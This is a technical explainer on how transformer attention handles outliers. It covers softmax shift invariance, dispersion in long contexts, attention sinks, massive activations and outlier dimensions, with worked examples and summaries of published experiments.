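# Do transformers have a general strategy for handling outliers? Softmax attention, attention sinks and outlier dimensions

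## What does softmax attention compute, and what counts as an outlier?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and passes information between them through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. In standard attention, a function called softmax turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to one. An attention head, the unit that computes one such set of weights, therefore cannot give every token a weight of zero, even when nothing in the text is relevant to it.

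One idea is that transformers handle outliers in general by spreading attention evenly over the remaining tokens, so that a strange or corrupted token loses its influence in the average. Testing this requires care because researchers use "outlier" to mean several different things.

### One token's path through a decoder layer

Most current language models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the tokens before it. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes the variant used in the Llama models, whose design strongly influenced Qwen and Mistral. As an example, we can follow the token "sat" in the text "The cat sat".

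The model first uses a lookup table to replace each token with a vector, its embedding. In Llama-3-8B this vector has 4,096 coordinates, also called dimensions or channels. Many models put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, which doesn't represent a word, before the text.

The vector for "sat" then goes through 32 layers. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so at any depth the vector equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer subtracts it.

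A layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Each begins by normalising a copy of the stream, which means dividing the vector by a measure of its overall size. The older recipe, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean:

yᵢ = gᵢ · (xᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's n coordinates, and gᵢ is a learned gain for coordinate i. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, dropped the mean and got comparable results with 7 to 64% less running time. Their formula, RMSNorm, is the one in Llama and Qwen:

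yᵢ = gᵢ · xᵢ / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²) / n)

The whole vector shares one divisor, so a single huge coordinate shrinks all the others. With every gain at 1, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) comes out of RMSNorm unchanged. Change the last coordinate to 100 and the result is roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2). The huge coordinate has lost its size as well: before the gain, no coordinate can leave RMSNorm larger than √n, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096. The residual stream itself still holds the raw 100, because current models normalise only the copy that enters each block. (Vaswani and colleagues normalised the sum itself after every addition.)

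Next comes attention. Each head multiplies every token's normalised vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query q, a key k and a value v. For "sat", the head compares the query of "sat" with the key of each visible token j. The result is a score, the logit sⱼ. Softmax turns the logits into weights αⱼ, and the head's output o is the weighted sum of the value vectors:

sⱼ = q · kⱼ / √d

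αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sₘ)

o = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

The number d is the number of coordinates in the query vector. If the coordinates of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without the division by √d, large dot products would push softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish and training slows.

The sum over m runs over the visible tokens only, because a causal mask sets the logit of every later token to −∞, and exp(−∞) is zero. So "sat" can attend only to BOS, "The", "cat" and itself. If the logits are 2 for "cat", 1 for "sat" and 0 for the other two, the weights are about 0.61 for "cat", 0.22 for "sat" and 0.08 each for BOS and "The". The exponential of a finite logit is never zero, so every visible token gets a positive weight. BOS can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1, and its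 vector at each layer is the same whatever text follows.

Another learned matrix maps each head's output back to 4,096 dimensions, and the layer adds the outputs of all 32 heads in this model to the residual stream. The feed-forward block then works on each token separately. It expands the normalised vector to 14,336 dimensions, applies a nonlinear function, contracts the result to 4,096 dimensions and adds it to the stream. After the last layer, one more normalisation and one more matrix produce a score for every possible next token.

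Attention is the only step here in which one token can affect another, so any defence against a bad token elsewhere in the text has to start there. Later steps may correct errors that attention lets through.

### What an attention map leaves out

An attention map is a grid of the weights α for every pair of tokens. Token j adds αⱼvⱼ to the output, so a token with a large weight in the map contributes almost nothing if its value vector is very short. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that such maps would make models easier to interpret, and the usual description encourages this. For example, the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents each row as a probability vector over the tokens that the current one reads from.

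*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured attention weights and vector lengths in BERT, an early language model without a causal mask, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Punctuation and special tokens had remarkably large weights but generally small contributions. For the separator token that marks the end of a passage, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, so the two largely cancelled. Very common words also contributed less, almost entirely because their vectors were shorter. A word's frequency rank (with the most common word ranked first) correlated at 0.75 with its vector length but at only 0.06 with its attention weight, so an attention map would not show this effect.

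Length doesn't fully determine a token's contribution either, since vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) therefore define a token's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the length of its value vector relative to the output, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. They use the value vectors after multiplication by the output matrix. Like attention weights, these contributions add up to one, but some can be negative. To compare measures, they ranked tokens by each one, zeroed the value vectors of the top-ranked or bottom-ranked tokens, and recorded how much the model's predictions worsened. Across four models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, contribution weights identified the important tokens best and raw attention weights did worst. The main test excluded the tokens known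 for inflated attention, so the weakness of raw attention weights extends to ordinary words.

A head can thus produce an output near zero, which researchers call a no-op, by putting its weight on value vectors that are short or that cancel, even though the weights still add up to one. The size of an odd token's weight is therefore not enough to show whether the token influences the output or the head has neutralised it.

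### What the word "outlier" covers

In the everyday sense, an outlier is an odd item in the input, such as a mislabelled example in a prompt, an irrelevant word or a corrupted character. We call this an *outlying token*, meaning a token whose content or vector is unlike those of the other tokens in the sequence.

An *attention sink* is a token that draws a large share of attention from many positions whatever its content. It is often the first token in the text. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, emphasizes that sinks receive a lot of attention but carry little information. It also gives a numerical test, which counts a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions exceeds some multiple of the average over tokens. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sets that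 multiple at 1,000. This is very strict, because the attention from each position sums to 1. The average token therefore receives a total of 1, and no token can pass the test in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

The remaining uses of the word refer to two patterns of extreme numbers in the hidden vectors. A *massive activation* is an enormous value that appears in a few dimensions at a few tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term for values with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median of the hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of about 40,000 values met this definition, all in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was over 2,000, while the median was 0.2.

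An *outlier dimension* is a fixed coordinate that is unusually large at most tokens. It is also called an outlier feature or a channel-wise outlier, and *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls it a residual sink.

| Term | What is unusual | Where it appears | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlying token | A token's content or whole vector | Anywhere in the input | A wrong label among the examples in a prompt |
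| Attention sink | The attention a token receives | A few tokens, often the first | BOS in many language models |
| Massive activation | Single values in the residual stream | Few tokens, few dimensions | Dimensions 1415 and 2533 in LLaMA2-7B |
| Outlier dimension | One coordinate of the residual stream | Most tokens, fixed dimensions | Dimension 1572 in Qwen3-Next |

Massive activations are still common. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 recent models on the same 5,000 texts, and 20 of the models met the 2024 criterion. Peak activations ranged from the low hundreds in parts of the Qwen3.5 family to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. A model's family predicted its peak better than its size did.

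These categories can overlap. In LLaMA2-7B, An and colleagues found that about 95% of the tokens with extreme activations were also attention sinks. Outlier dimensions and massive activations can also share a coordinate. In Qwen3-235B, Qiu and colleagues found that dimension 1423 is large at most tokens and exceeds 1,000 at the first one. But Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them carried massive activations. Qiu and colleagues also found that Qwen3-Next has a clear outlier dimension but no prominent massive activations, with a peak of only 38.5.

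Researchers disagree about whether OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS has massive activations. Qiu and colleagues report outlier dimensions but no massive activations, whereas Chen and colleagues measured a value of 43,008 in GPT-OSS-20B and count it among the models that have them. The 2024 criterion applies to one token's vector at a time and involves no comparison with other tokens, so a strong enough outlier dimension would meet it. This may explain the disagreement.

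### Why extreme values are costly

Engineers save memory and time by storing a model's numbers in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, a step known as quantisation. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, explains why extreme values get in the way. A separate scale for every number would save nothing, so a whole group of numbers shares one, and the largest number in the group sets it. With b bits, the distance between neighbouring grid points in the usual symmetric scheme is

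step = max|x| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

For 4 bits, the step is the largest absolute value divided by 7. If fifteen of sixteen values lie between −1 and 1 and the last is 70, the step is 10 and the other fifteen all round to zero. Without the 70, the step would be about 0.14. The average squared rounding error grows with the square of the step, so it quadruples when the largest absolute value doubles.

Clipping the extreme values works poorly because models depend on them. Chen and colleagues tested eight models at 8 bits, with and without clipping. Without clipping, the signal in Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has very low peaks, was about 800 times as strong as the rounding error (29.1 decibels). In most models with medium or high peaks, the signal was 10 to 25 times as strong as the error, and clipping the top 0.1% of values made the error nearly as large as the signal. Peak size doesn't fully explain these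 differences, since two other Qwen3.5 models with fairly low peaks also did much worse than Qwen3.5-0.8B.

Massive activations and outlier dimensions reduce numerical resolution in different ways. If a whole block of activations shares one scale, a few massive activations can leave the entire block with poor resolution. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same danger for stored keys and values. Jokar gives one scale per token as the usual choice for activations, in which case a massive activation harms only its own token. An outlier dimension is present in nearly every token's vector, so it lowers the resolution for nearly all of them. *OCGQuant* (2026) documents this pattern in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, where the large values form continuous bands across tokens in a small set of channels.

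### The question in two parts

Softmax attention weights each token by how well its key matches the query compared with the other keys. The formula doesn't test whether a token is an outlier, and an outlier's key may match the query badly or extremely well. Whether attention neutralises an outlier by spreading its weight over the other tokens therefore depends on what training does to the queries, keys and values.

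The formulas give some reason to expect a link between attention sinks, massive activations and outlier dimensions. Softmax divides by a sum over tokens and RMSNorm by a sum over dimensions, so in both a single large entry shrinks all the others. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that trained models use sinks and outlier dimensions for this kind of rescaling. If they are right, the extreme values are part of the model's normal working. An outlying token, by contrast, comes from the input, and a model with many useful extreme values could still have no defence against it.

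## Where does attention go by default when a token is uninformative?

Softmax produces equal attention weights only when the logits are equal, and training usually makes them unequal. So when a token is uninformative, a head usually won't share that token's weight equally among the others, as it would if transformers neutralised outliers by even spreading.

### Softmax only compares scores

Dividing one attention weight by another from the same head gives

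αᵢ / αⱼ = exp(sᵢ − sⱼ)

Softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits. Adding a constant c to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(c), which cancels when softmax divides by the sum. The logits (2, 1, 0, 0) and (−98, −99, −100, −100) therefore give identical weights. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) uses this property, called shift invariance, to explain why a head cannot reduce its total attention by lowering all its logits together. Because no logit value is low enough by itself to exclude a token, a token gets a weight near zero only if its logit is far below some other token's, or if a great many tokens share the total.

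When all n logits are equal, each weight is exactly 1/n, whatever value the logits share. A head therefore assigns the same weights when every token is an equally poor match as when every token is an equally good one.

Attention is exactly uniform when all the logits are equal. This happens if the query vector is zero or perpendicular to every key, because every dot product is then zero. It also happens if the keys are identical, because they all have the same dot product with any query. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026), which studies models that predict a number from a set of items, describes an approximate version of the second case, in which the weights flatten to about 1/n when the items are nearly alike.

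An uninformative token among informative ones is a different case. Suppose that one token's key is zero, or perpendicular to the query. Its logit is then 0, which is a score like any other, and its weight depends on the rest of the text. Among four visible tokens, it gets:

- 0.04 if the other three have logits of 2
- 0.25 if the other three have logits of 0
- 0.71 if the other three have logits of −2

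In the last case, a token unrelated to the query gets most of the attention because the other keys point away from the query. For a head to ignore a token, that token's key must therefore match the query clearly worse than the other keys do, which only training can achieve.

In 2023 Miller proposed adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which makes zero a fixed reference point for the logits. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) points out that this is equivalent to adding a phantom key with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zero, so any weight on it adds nothing to the output. If four tokens have logits of −5, standard softmax still gives each of them a weight of 0.25, whereas the modified version gives all four together 0.026. But to keep the total weight on tokens low, the head has to score them lower as the text grows. If n tokens share the same logit, their total weight drops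 below one half only when that logit is below −log n, which is about −6.9 for 1,000 tokens.

### Where the freed weight goes

Now suppose that a head does manage to push one token's weight down. We can return to the token "sat" in "The cat sat", where the logits were 2 for "cat", 1 for "sat" and 0 for BOS and "The". If we remove "cat", softmax divides the remaining exponentials by a smaller sum:

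| | "cat" | "sat" | BOS | "The" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| After removing "cat" | 0 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| If its weight were split evenly | 0 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Renormalisation multiplies each remaining weight by the same factor, 1/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6. This preserves their ratios, so "sat", which already had more weight than BOS, gets more of the freed weight. If one token's weight falls only partly, from a to b, while the other logits stay fixed, every other weight is multiplied by (1 − b)/(1 − a). The freed weight is split evenly only when the remaining logits are equal.

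The difference is large when one of the remaining tokens already has a much higher logit than the others. If a head has one token at a logit of 8 and 98 others at 0, and a further token loses its weight, about 97% of that weight goes to the token at 8 and about 0.03% to each of the 98 others. In a head with an attention sink, the token with the highest logit is usually the sink.

A model can also silence a token by shrinking its value vector, which leaves the attention weights unchanged. If the value of "cat" were zero, the other three tokens would keep their original weights, which add up to 0.39, and the head's output would be 0.39 times what it is after removal. Wang proves that multiplying each value vector by its own factor gⱼ is equivalent to reweighting the tokens in proportion to αⱼgⱼ and then multiplying the output by Z = Σⱼ αⱼgⱼ, the share of the attention that survives. In the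 small language models that Wang trained, a learned gate that performed only the reweighting opened almost fully and brought no benefit. This may be because queries and keys can already shift weight between tokens, whereas standard attention has no separate control over the total.

### Is an even average a way to abstain?

Someone could accept all this and still defend uniform attention as a form of abstention. Value vectors can cancel, and the average of many unrelated ones is short. If the n value vectors have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other, the squared length of their mean is

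‖(1/n) Σⱼ vⱼ‖² = (1/n²) · n = 1/n

so the mean has length 1/√n. That is 0.1 for 100 tokens and 0.01 for 10,000. On this view, a head with nothing to report could spread its weight evenly and let the values cancel.

The argument fails when the value vectors share a component. If each is vⱼ = m + uⱼ, where m is the shared component and the uⱼ are unit vectors perpendicular to m and to each other, the squared length of their mean is ‖m‖² + 1/n. As n grows, 1/n vanishes and the output tends to m. If m has length 0.3, the mean has length 0.316 for 100 tokens and 0.300 for 10,000. Even a small overlap keeps the mean from shrinking to zero, since unit vectors with an average pairwise cosine of 0.1 have a mean of length at least 0.316, however many there are.

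*Attention-based clustering* (2025) finds the same problem in a simplified attention head that must locate the centre of a cluster. When the head's query doesn't match the token at all, the head outputs the mean of the whole sequence, and the model needs a separate centring step to remove that mean. Real models have no such step by default. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) assumes zero-mean values in a proof but notes that nothing strictly enforces this in practice.

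If the leftover mean m is the same for every input, later layers can learn to offset it, so the head effectively contributes nothing. But when m varies with the text, the head's output still carries information about the text.

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, has heads that come close enough to uniform attention to test this. In its first layer, a token's logit is approximately the sum of a part that depends on its position and a part that depends on which token it is. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product, so the weight on token i is approximately

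αᵢ = pᵢfᵢ / Σⱼ pⱼfⱼ

where p is the positional factor and f the content factor. This approximation typically misplaces only about 5% of the attention. In six of the layer's twelve heads, the positional factor fades roughly exponentially over the previous 50 tokens or so, and the content factor varies fairly little. The heads are not identical: one leans towards keywords, another towards function words such as "the", and a third towards earlier copies of the current token. But each one reads broadly from the recent text, largely whatever it contains.

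The denominator in these heads is also stable. If the positional factors are scaled to sum to 1 and tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution, the variance of the denominator equals the variance of f times the sum of the squared positional factors. For a head spread evenly over m tokens, that sum is 1/m. With 50 tokens, swapping one ordinary word for another hardly changes the weights on the rest. Even removing a word that receives one fiftieth of the attention raises each of the other weights by about 2%.

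The output of these six heads approximates a "bag of words", a running summary of which tokens have appeared recently, without their exact order. Their flat attention is therefore not a way to abstain, since abstaining should produce an output close to zero or a constant. Neurons in the first feed-forward block use this summary to detect broad properties of the text. For example, one neuron responds to Commonwealth spelling and vocabulary. Recent words such as "London", "colour" and "favour" raise its activation, while "color", "program" and "mom" lower it. About 100 of the layer's 3,072 neurons respond strongly to this kind of averaged context.

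When attention averages over fifty words, one odd word has little influence on the result, unless its value vector is unusually large or its key attracts much more than a fiftieth of the weight. This is the best case for the even-spreading idea, since dilution does protect the average here. But the protection is a side effect of averaging over many words, which dilutes a crucial word as much as a corrupted one.

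### Attention flattens as the text grows

A head that concentrates sharply on one token in a short text can become nearly uniform in a long one. Suppose that the best-matching token leads n − 1 equal rivals by a margin Δ. Its weight is

exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + n − 1)

For Δ = 5 the weight is 0.60 with 100 tokens, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. The token's score still leads by the same margin, but there are now so many other tokens that together they outweigh it. The token needs a lead of log(n − 1) to keep half the weight, which is about 9.2 for 10,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million.

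In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) call this dispersion and prove that standard transformers cannot avoid it. Let δ be the spread between a head's largest and smallest logit. If δ stays below a fixed limit as the number of tokens n grows, every weight lies between exp(−δ)/n and exp(δ)/n, so all the weights shrink in proportion to 1/n. Such a limit exists because a language model has a finite vocabulary, so its input vectors come from a bounded set. Feed-forward blocks are continuous, so they map a closed, bounded set to another one, and attention takes weighted averages, which stay within the range of the vectors they combine. The queries, keys and logits of a trained model therefore stay within limits that don't depend on the length of the text.

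The theorem guarantees that dispersion happens at some length, but not that the length is realistic. To test this, Veličković and colleagues fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two Gemma models. The spread averaged 5.7 in the 2-billion-parameter model and 5.8 in the 7-billion-parameter one. By the formula above, a head with a spread of 5.7 over 4,000 visible tokens can give no token more than about 7% of its attention. But the largest spread in the smaller model was 14.8, which allows a head to put almost all its weight on one token out of 4,000, and the largest in the larger model was 32.7. At this length, dispersion therefore constrains the typical head in practice, but not the sharpest ones. The theorem doesn't apply to heads that see only a fixed window of recent tokens, because their n stops growing.

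In a separate experiment, the same researchers trained a small network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of at most 16 and report one of its features. As the test sets grew beyond that size, the attention weights became closer to uniform and accuracy collapsed. Sharpening the softmax at test time, by an amount that depended on how diffuse the weights were, helped only slightly.

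Li, Boduljak and Zhou studied how dispersion affects the head's output. They proved that if the tokens are independent draws from a fixed vocabulary and the values have mean zero, the variance of each output coordinate across texts tends to zero as the texts get longer. They then measured one coordinate in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B over 100 sequences at each length. With random tokens and no positional information, its standard deviation fell roughly as 1/√n, as it would for an ordinary average. With positional information, and with real sentences, the independence assumption fails, but the standard deviation still clearly fell.

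The vanishing variance means that the outputs for different texts become alike, but they could all be approaching the same large vector, so this result doesn't show that attention abstains in long texts. Even zero-mean values don't guarantee an output near zero, because a head that consistently favours certain tokens will converge on the average of those tokens' values. The change also affects later layers, because a feed-forward block that learned from widely varying outputs on short texts receives tightly clustered ones on long texts. Applying LayerNorm directly to the attention output restores its overall scale, and doing so slightly improved accuracy at finding the largest item and looking up a key in a dictionary.

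| Task and method | 16 items | 1,024 items | 16,384 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest item, Veličković and colleagues | 98.6% | 53.8% | 12.4% |
| The same, with sharpened softmax | 98.6% | 57.7% | 14.0% |
| Largest item, Li, Boduljak and Zhou | 99.6% | 78.0% | 20.8% |
| The same, with LayerNorm | 99.6% | 81.0% | 22.6% |
| Dictionary lookup, Li, Boduljak and Zhou | 99.3% | 67.6% | 17.8% |
| The same, with LayerNorm | 99.4% | 71.7% | 22.4% |

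All these models were tiny and trained on 16 items at most, so the exact figures are weak evidence about large language models, which train on long texts and have many heads. But the mechanism is general. *SEMA* (2025) extends the dispersion result to other kinds of attention, including differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another to try to cancel noise.

As a text gets longer, dispersion reduces the attention on a corrupted token whose logit is only moderately above the rest. Dispersion also reduces the attention on the one sentence that answers the user's question.

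### How evenly do trained heads attend?

Researchers usually measure the spread of attention by its entropy:

H = −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ

The entropy H is 0 when one token has all the weight and log n when attention is uniform over n tokens. Its exponential, exp(H), is easier to picture because it is the number of tokens over which an even split would have the same entropy. Dividing H by log n gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1, which can be compared across texts of different lengths.

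Before training, attention is close to uniform in the usual setup. Dividing by √d is meant to give the logits a standard deviation of about 1. For 1,000 independent, normally distributed logits with that standard deviation, the entropy is about 6.4 out of a maximum of 6.9, equivalent to an even split over roughly 600 tokens. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) derives how large random logits must be before this changes. In the limit of very long texts, there is a sharp threshold, which for n unrelated input tokens is a standard deviation of √(2 log n), or about 3.7 for 1,024 tokens. No single token gets a noticeable share of the attention until the logits pass this threshold, after which a few arbitrary tokens get much of it.

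Both sides of the threshold have drawbacks. Uniform attention without a causal mask sends the same average to every position, which can make all the token vectors alike after many layers, a failure known as rank collapse. Strong residual connections prevent this by preserving each token's own vector. Giorlandino and Goldt trained 60-layer BERT models and found that they failed to learn if they started with either collapsed token vectors or attention locked onto a few random tokens. The models that trained well combined small query and key weights with strong residual connections. Near-uniform attention is therefore a good starting point if the residual stream limits the damage from averaging.

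Training then moves most heads away from it quickly. *S^3* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) ran saved checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B on ten fixed passages of 1,024 tokens and found that the entire fall in attention entropy took place in about the first 2% of training. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked every head in a Llama-style model of about 575 million parameters as it was trained from scratch. Entropy generally fell early, and heads in deeper layers diverged from each other sooner than those in shallow layers. But all 16 heads in the first layer kept a normalised entropy close to 1 throughout. The paper measured only the attention of the last token in each text, but this first-layer result fits the broad first-layer heads in GPT-2.

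The same researchers tested the effect of disabling high-entropy heads. In Qwen3-0.6B, four heads had normalised entropy above 0.5 on all 11 test tasks, three in the first layer and one in the second. Disabling these four cut the model's score on the maths test GSM8K from 32 to 7 and on the general-knowledge test MMLU from 50.5 to 18. Disabling three heads with consistently low entropy lowered the scores by only 3 and 4.5 points respectively. If spreading attention widely were a way of doing nothing, disabling the high-entropy heads should have done less damage than disabling the low-entropy ones.

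Two details weaken this evidence. The control sets of four randomly chosen heads did much less damage, but none included a first-layer head, so part of the effect may come from the layer and not from the entropy. A normalised entropy of 0.5 is also far from uniform, since it corresponds to an even split over √n tokens, or about nine in a GSM8K question of average length. The attention maps show that these heads pick out relevant tokens from across the whole text.

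Another experiment targeted heads whose attention weights barely depend on the text. Li, Tai and colleagues (*When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, 2026) trained a language model with 124 million parameters and 144 heads. Halfway through training, they took the quarter of heads whose attention varied least between texts and replaced each one's attention weights with a fixed pattern, fitted to its average. The value vectors still depended on the text. By the end of training, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was only 0.77% higher than in the unmodified model. The selected heads were mostly in early layers. Compared with other heads in the same layers, they spread their attention more evenly (normalised entropy of 0.84 against 0.68) and gave less of it to the latest 64 tokens (19% against 41%). For a query with 4,096 visible tokens, those entropies would correspond to even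 splits over about 1,060 and 280 tokens.

So a sizeable group of heads in this model does something close to fixed, broad averaging. With further training, freezing half of all the heads raised perplexity by 2.5%, while deleting them raised it by 3.0%. This suggests that the averages were of some use, though the rest of the network could make up for most of the loss. The weights were also less constant than the first result suggests, because freezing a quarter of the heads without further training raised perplexity by 8.2%. In Qwen3-4B, freezing 10% of the heads, also without further training, lowered accuracy on five tasks by an average of 0.37 percentage points.

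Elsewhere, attention is much more concentrated. In the last four layers of the standard, non-reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, Ma and colleagues measured an average entropy of 0.87 on maths problems, equivalent to an even split over fewer than three tokens. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) identifies some heads whose entropy stays near 0.00001 for every query, meaning they put practically all their weight on one token, and others whose entropy varies with the query. In the model with reused layers that *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) examines, most heads are neither very concentrated nor very diffuse. Of its 100 heads, 7 had an entropy above 4 and 2 had one below 1, and the average was close to 3, equivalent to an even split over about 20 tokens.

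Attention is uniform by default before training, and some early heads remain roughly uniform afterward. In Qwen3-0.6B, most of the low-entropy heads that Chen, Chen and colleagues inspected instead concentrated on a few nearby tokens or on an attention sink.

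## What do trained heads do with attention they do not need?

When a head in a trained language model has no relevant token to attend to, it usually puts most of its attention on a single token, often the first, whose value vector is close to zero. This attention sink lets the head add almost nothing to the residual stream, but researchers disagree about whether that is the main purpose of sinks. Sinks may also limit how strongly tokens influence one another, and some sinks in image models send the same signal to every token.

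### How researchers found attention sinks

In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator token, which appears twice in each passage. If attention were spread evenly over a 128-token passage, the two separators would get about 1.6% of it.

Clark and colleagues proposed that attending to the separator is a no-op, which a head uses when its function doesn't apply. In one layer 8 head, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator. They also found that from layer 5 onward, small changes in the attention to the separator had very little effect on BERT's prediction error. If the separator were instead collecting a summary of the passage for other tokens to read, it should have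 attended widely, but it gave over 90% of its attention to itself and the other separator.

Removing a sink altogether is another matter. When a language model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. An obvious way to save memory in a long conversation is to keep only the most recent tokens, but Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, showed that this fails once the first tokens leave the cache. They introduced the term "attention sink" to explain the failure. These are their results for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens:

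| Tokens in the cache | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

The line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the meaning of the first tokens hardly mattered. Dropping the first tokens hurt some models more than others. In Falcon-7B, perplexity rose only from about 12 to 18.

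Renormalisation explains why losing a meaningless token can be so harmful. If a sink holds 0.9 of a head's attention, removing it multiplies every other weight by 10. A head that was adding almost nothing now adds a full-strength average of the remaining tokens. In Llama-2-7B, Xiao and colleagues saw heavy attention to the first token in every layer after the first two, so removing that token would disrupt many heads at once.

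### How common are sinks now?

Sinks remain widespread in models newer than BERT and Llama 2. Researchers often report a sink rate, which is the share of a model's heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold, usually 0.3. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8 and found sink rates of 46% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, 73% in the 70-billion one and 78% in the 405-billion one.

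Attention sinks also appear in newer designs. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that many heads give substantial attention to the first token, and that some of them still do so when the model has a separate, learnable sink. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, found sink-like states in Qwen3.6-27B that appear, disappear and reappear from layer to layer.

The strength of a sink can depend heavily on chance. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) trained a small standard model three times and found that the first position received 45.5%, 40.5% and 8.9% of attention, an average of 31.6%.

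*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that sink rates tend to fall as texts get longer. One reason is that the average weight per visible token is higher in a short text, so any fixed threshold is easier to pass. Sink rates from texts of different lengths are therefore hard to compare.

### How a sink lets a head do nothing

*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* found that the first token in Llama-3-8B has much shorter key and value vectors than other tokens. The short values keep its contribution small despite the heavy attention it receives. Its short keys can still produce high logits because a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as their lengths. For the same query, a key of length 2 at a cosine of 0.8 gives twice the logit of a key of length 8 at a cosine of 0.1. The first token's key points in nearly the same direction as the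 queries of later tokens, so it acts like a constant bias toward the sink.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head that concentrates on one token can only do nothing if that token's value vector is short:

‖v_s‖ ≤ (δ + εV_max) / (1 − ε)

Here v_s is the sink's value vector and ‖v_s‖ is its length. The head gives the sink a weight of at least 1 − ε, so all other tokens together receive at most ε. V_max is the length of the longest value vector in the text, and δ is the greatest output length that still counts as doing nothing.

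The other tokens together contribute a vector of length at most εV_max. If the sink's contribution were longer than δ + εV_max, they couldn't cancel enough of it to bring the output's length down to δ. Dividing δ + εV_max by the sink's weight, which is at least 1 − ε, gives the limit on ‖v_s‖.

For example, let V_max be 1 and δ be 0.01. If the sink gets 99% of the attention, its value vector can have a length of at most about 0.02. If the head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, ε is 0.99 and the limit is 100, which rules out nothing. So a head that concentrates its attention on the sink needs a short value vector there to do nothing, but one that spreads its attention evenly can have value vectors of ordinary length if they cancel out.

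A head with a sink of this kind can still produce some output. If it gives 80% of its attention to a token with a value of zero, the other 20% can produce an output of up to 0.2 V_max. The heads that passed the 0.8 threshold in Llama 3.1 may therefore still be writing to the residual stream.

Training could in principle teach a head either to spread its attention evenly or to use a sink, so Fesser and colleagues built a toy task to see which solution emerges. A single attention head received 32 random vectors. It had to output zero for some of them, depending on their direction, and reproduce the others. Spreading attention evenly would have been a fairly good way to output zero, since the mean of 32 independent random vectors is only about 18% as long as one of them. But in all the runs tested, training produced a sink with a value vector close to zero.

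In a related task, the researchers supplied a dedicated first token that carried no information about the input. Tokens that needed no update gave it 99.3% of their attention, while tokens that needed one gave it 1.2%. Its value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. The researchers then changed the trained model in several ways:

| Change to the trained model | Error |
|---|---|
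| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Remove the sink and renormalise the other weights | 0.144 |
| Give the sink an ordinary token's value | 0.500 |

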